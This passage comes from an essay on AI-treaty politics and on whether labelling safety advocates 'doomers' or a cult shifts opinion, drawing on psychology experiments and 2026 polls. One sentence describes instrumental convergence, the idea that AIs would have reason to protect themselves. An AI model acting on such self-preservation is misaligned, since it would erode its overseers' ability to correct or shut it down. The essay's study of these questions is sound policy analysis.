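Sanders and Casar's bill is the closest of these to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it is a national law. It could stop companies in California but would have no force in Hangzhou, so Trump's objection about China applies more strongly to it than to a treaty that bound both countries. Reason criticized the bill on other grounds in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

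The Manchester Compact is international but much weaker. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office says Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The G20, unlike the September call, includes both the United States and China. It also normally works by consensus, so Trump could hold up a text or stay away, as he did when South Africa hosted the leaders in 2025. The other leaders adopted a declaration without him and could do so again, but principles on frontier AI would matter much less without the country where most of the leading companies are based.

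Meanwhile, governments elsewhere had kept building on one another's texts. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), signed on 9 November, cites the September call among the efforts that prepared the way for it and lists verification among the areas where signatories wanted quick results. Trump's posts did not stop this work. They may have mattered more for a treaty, because an American president has to negotiate one and get two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. None of the measures that advanced in the autumn was a treaty with inspectors and penalties. The hostile language may have helped prevent one, but negotiators would have struggled to produce such a treaty in three months even without it.

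### What would show that the framing changed a decision

Documents would be the most direct evidence. If a draft of the White House accord from early September had made the audits compulsory, and an official had struck that out, noting that the idea came from doomers, that would show that the label influenced the decision. If the official had instead written that compulsory audits would help China, that would support the rival explanation. Officials' memoirs and testimony could also help, though people tend to remember their reasons as good ones.

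Bannon and other Trump allies asked in May for a national licence for powerful models, and in September Amodei asked governments to require outside evaluators. Neither got a law, and Duball reports that the United States kept to self-regulation. If officials had given Bannon what they refused Amodei, Amodei's reputation as a doomer would be a plausible reason. One comparison can't settle much, particularly as the two requests differed, but it suggests that officials objected to binding rules more than to the people asking for them.

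A change in whom agencies listen to would be easier to miss. If agencies stopped inviting researchers with ties to effective altruism, or turned down their grant applications, the label could affect policy without appearing in any decision. Investigators could check for this by comparing meeting records and lists of advisers from before and after 2025. The clearest change of this kind so far came in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials presumably disliked the word "safety", but the centre continued to test models.

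## Experiments and surveys on whether such labels change minds

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of calling treaty advocates doomers, a cult or a religion. Officials seldom record that such words influenced them, but psychologists can test the words on the public. The closest evidence comes from research on other labels, frightening messages and religious messengers, and from polls about AI.

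The missing experiment would be easy to design. Researchers would show everyone the same draft AI treaty, tell a random half that campaigners had written it and the other half that "a doomsday cult" had, and ask whether they supported it. If the cult label cut support from 60 percent to 56 percent, researchers would need about 2,400 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

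Recent AI studies test something other than the effect of these labels. Participants in the "Doomsday" condition of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) read articles about severe, large-scale risks, but the articles contained no insults toward the people giving the warnings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) mentions name-calling such as "doomer", but its survey asked 111 AI experts what they knew about safety ideas and what objections they had to them. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves. This suggests that many experts who are unmoved by the warnings may never have encountered one of the main arguments for them, whatever they think of the people making it.

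### Labels on groups and labels on claims

The most relevant test of the word "cult" is Pfeifer's *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992). Participants read the same description of a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination, but the group was called the Moonies (a common name for followers of the Unification Church) for some participants and the US Marines or the Catholic Church for others. The name significantly changed how participants rated both the group's techniques and the young man. Participants had learned most of what they knew about cults from indirect sources.

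If this result carries over, people could see the eight-week Berkeley fellowship for video makers as either recruitment or ordinary training, depending on what someone had called it beforehand. But Pfeifer's participants were judging a group's methods and were not asked whether the Moonies' beliefs were true. The Moonies also already had a bad reputation, whereas a critic who calls AI safety campaigners a cult must first persuade the audience that the comparison fits.

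Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016) comes closer to testing belief, with two experiments on the phrase "conspiracy theory". In the first, 150 people recruited online judged how likely various historical and speculative theories were to be true. They rated the theories no less likely when Wood called them "conspiracy theories" than when he called them "ideas". In the second, 802 people read a news article about invented allegations of corruption, and the label again made no difference to belief.

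Douglas and colleagues repeated the test with 170 people in *Is the label ‘conspiracy theory’ a cause or a consequence of disbelief* and also found no sign that the label reduced belief. They then asked whether disbelief might instead lead people to use the label. According to the British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing*, 199 students rated how far they agreed with a list of statements and how readily they would call each one a conspiracy theory. The less they believed a statement, the more willing they were to use the label. Likewise, people may call AI warnings a cult because they have already decided that the warnings are false. A survey that found more opposition to a treaty among people who use the word "cult" would therefore not show that the word had caused the opposition.

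Finding no effect does not prove that there is none. A study with 802 people in two equal groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and could easily miss a smaller one. "Conspiracy theory" may also be an unusually weak insult. Wood suggested that films have made such theories look romantic, which few films do for cults, and that people now use the phrase for fairly ordinary suspicions.

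The two lines of research suggest that a label may damage a group's reputation more easily than it changes beliefs about the world. If so, calling treaty advocates a cult could make them less welcome in an office without convincing anyone there that AI is safe. This is only a guess, since the experiments used different labels and were more than twenty years apart, and nobody has compared the two effects in one study.

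Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, ran surveys and experiments on how the public responds to the movement's vocabulary. People generally liked specific causes such as AI safety better than effective altruism or longtermism, and they liked longtermism least across several studies. So critics who describe a campaign for AI rules as an effective altruist project are probably giving it a less popular name. But people who dislike a movement's name may still support a rule that the movement favors.

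### Whether apocalyptic messages backfire

Advocates might also lose support by sounding apocalyptic, whatever their opponents call them. The classic evidence is *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper on climate messages by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They first measured how strongly 97 students believed that the world is just and people get what they deserve. The students then read an article on global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. The frightening version made students who strongly believed in a just world more sceptical about global warming. In a second study, with 45 people, Feinberg and Willer used a word task to bring the idea of a just world to mind before showing frightening videos. Participants who had done this task became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

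The explanation is that a catastrophe that kills innocent children contradicts the belief that the world is fair, and some people would sooner deny the catastrophe than give up that belief. A warning that AI will kill everyone should, if anything, contradict the belief more strongly. But the samples were small, and the first result depends on a difference between two kinds of student, which is especially hard to measure reliably with only 97 students.

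In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger study, with more mixed results, that tested eleven climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The gloomiest message was the best at getting people to share climate information on social media. None of the eleven persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees. The study did not repeat Feinberg and Willer's design, so it doesn't refute their findings, but it suggests that gloomy messages encourage sharing and that people are much more willing to share a warning than to act on it.

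For AI, the most useful experiment is probably a master's dissertation. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, describes randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised the share who gave the risk the highest score on a seven-point scale from 2 percent to 9 percent, and cut the share who gave it the lowest score to a third of the level among people who read nothing. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect but didn't cancel it.

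The policy results were less uniform. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant differences between them. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which helped the hopeful article. The frightening article was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause in AI development. If this holds up, campaigners who want a halt have a reason to frighten people, while those who want inspectors and licences could do as well by explaining how these would work. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and each version was a single article, so something other than its emotional tone could explain the differences. Still, there was no sign of the backlash one would expect from Feinberg and Willer's work.

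In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked which was most likely and which was least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times. Of the six themes, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. People aged 18 to 24 rated the existential risk messages higher than other age groups did, but still ranked them fourth.

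This method makes people choose among messages, so it shows which are stronger but not whether a weak one has any effect. A message about extinction could persuade thousands of people and still rank last. The researchers explain the result partly by the theory that people become defensive when reminded of death, but a replication project in 21 laboratories failed to reproduce a classic version of that effect. A simpler explanation is that in 2025 most people had never seen an AI do anything like an attack.

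Focus groups in the summer of 2026 offer some support for the simpler explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which liberals and conservatives recorded their reactions to scripts about AI risk as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as fearmongering.

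The August script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator*. Future studies could test whether advocates can similarly disarm the comparison with religion by raising it first. However, the researchers changed several parts of the script at once and did not report the number of participants, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from mentioning Hugging Face. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a larger experiment that supports the general point about concrete cases. Its 1,794 participants became more concerned after reading any of several stories about harm from AI, and most concerned when the story had an identifiable victim.

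### What happened when a pope spoke about climate change

The best-known study of a religious messenger concerns *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Nan Li and colleagues, 2016) draws on telephone interviews with 2,755 Americans, about half before the encyclical came out and half after. Overall, people who had heard of it were no more concerned about climate change than people who hadn't. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it also saw the pope as less credible on the climate.

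This suggests that Leo XIV may struggle to win over American conservatives, but people were not randomly assigned to hear about the encyclical. Conservatives who follow the news closely may have been both more sceptical about climate change and more likely to notice the encyclical. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which respondents saw a photograph of Francis before answering questions about climate change. Seeing him made people more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. Both findings may be right, because a photograph is much gentler than an encyclical that tells people how to live.

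Climate change was also already a partisan issue in 2015, while Americans were still less divided about AI when Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*. That gives him more room to persuade conservatives, and perhaps gives him and his critics more room to make AI partisan. No comparable before-and-after study of the encyclical appears to have been published yet. Researchers would have to separate the effect of Leo's message from the effect of hearing Thiel, an admired investor, denounce him.

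### The polls of 2026

In September 2026 pollsters were asking Americans about extinction while President Trump was calling the danger a hoax. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll on the size of the risk, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers concern and trust. Two other surveys help interpret these results. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey from May and June, before the Hugging Face attack, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2026 with 2023.

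| Source | Dates and respondents | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said yes |
| The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026, adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
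| YouGov | 2023 and 2026, liberals and conservatives | Are you concerned about AI causing the end of humanity? | Liberals rose from 42% to 61%, conservatives went from 45% to 44% |

The totals of 27, 63 and 73 percent are less contradictory than they look because they come from different questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten can truthfully call it a moderate risk, be very concerned about it and still say it isn't likely. A campaigner who quotes only the largest figure and an opponent who quotes only the smallest differ mostly in which question they have chosen.

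In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Hashim and colleagues report that 17 percent of each group thought destruction almost certain. More respondents wanted to pause AI development than to continue it, by 48 percent to 31 percent, and even among Trump voters 44 percent chose a pause. The pause option described today's AI as "good enough," which may have made pausing sound like less of a loss.

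Voters also seem to believe AI executives' warnings without trusting the executives in general. About half of the Politico respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. In another poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60 percent of voters, and 65 percent of swing voters, said the executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Yet 74 percent told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These views are compatible, since people can distrust an executive and still believe him when he admits that his own product is dangerous.

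These questions test the hoax charge much better than the cult charge, since cult members are sincere too. To test the cult charge, pollsters would have to ask whether people who warn about AI reached their view through evidence or group pressure.

### Why high concern doesn't show that ridicule fails

Polls reflect the effect of ridicule together with everything else that has influenced people's opinions. Suppose the Hugging Face attack and the executives' warnings raised the share of people who see a serious risk from 50 percent to 65 percent, and ridicule then brought it down to 60 percent. Pollsters would record a ten-point rise even though ridicule had lowered the share by five points.

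The Politico poll is especially weak evidence about the effect of Trump's posts because of its timing. He published them on 14 September, the second of the poll's three days, so some people answered before the posts appeared. *Trump and AI* (2026), a separate online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that only 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, although 77 percent approved of his performance as president. Among Republicans, 73 percent considered safety more important than innovation. Evidently his supporters had not all adopted his view within two days, but 42 percent weren't sure what they thought of his AI policy, and a repeated message might later persuade them.

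In YouGov's polling, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, but liberals' concern has since risen by 19 points while conservatives' has stayed flat. Ridiculing people as doomers may have stopped conservatives from becoming more worried as AI improved. But liberals may simply have grown more suspicious of an industry whose leaders were appearing beside Trump, in which case the gap would have opened even without the ridicule.

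Ridicule might also leave people's beliefs unchanged but make them reluctant to act on them. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Voters may simply be more concerned about other problems. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common objection to the 2023 extinction statement was that other priorities mattered more. About 36 percent of those who disagreed with the statement raised this objection, and climate change came up particularly often.

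### From survey respondents to senators and diplomats

Political scientists have sometimes run the same experiment on politicians or officials and on ordinary citizens. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 review of such studies, *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. So there is no good reason to assume that legislators are immune to labels because they are better informed. Pfeifer's result about groups may matter more to senators than to survey respondents, since senators decide whom to meet, hire and appear beside, and opponents can use those choices against them.

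On the other hand, legislators hear a label for years and are accountable to a party, donors and voters, while a survey respondent reads it once and answers alone. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She blamed the money flowing to the opposing camps, an influence that an experiment changing one word in a newspaper article cannot reproduce.

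Most of the poll questions also concern easier choices than a treaty. In Quinnipiac University's survey, 86 percent of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, but they did not have to consider foreign inspectors in American data centres. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the real trade-off with a question about whether a country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty, though the question doesn't mention AI. Some conservative men in the Engagious focus groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of those who worried supported a binding international agreement. A national law would not meet their objection, so for them China was a reason to want a treaty. They were only a handful of people, but a treaty needs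 67 votes in the Senate, so supporters will have to persuade senators who represent voters like them.

These experiments apply even less to diplomats, who follow instructions from their capitals. Most of those capitals are in countries where no one has polled voters about "doomers". An American insult might have no effect there, or might even help a proposal that the American president dislikes. A researcher could test this by giving foreign ministry officials the same draft treaty with different descriptions of its supporters. But few ministries would agree to take part, and officials who did would know that their answers wouldn't affect a real treaty.
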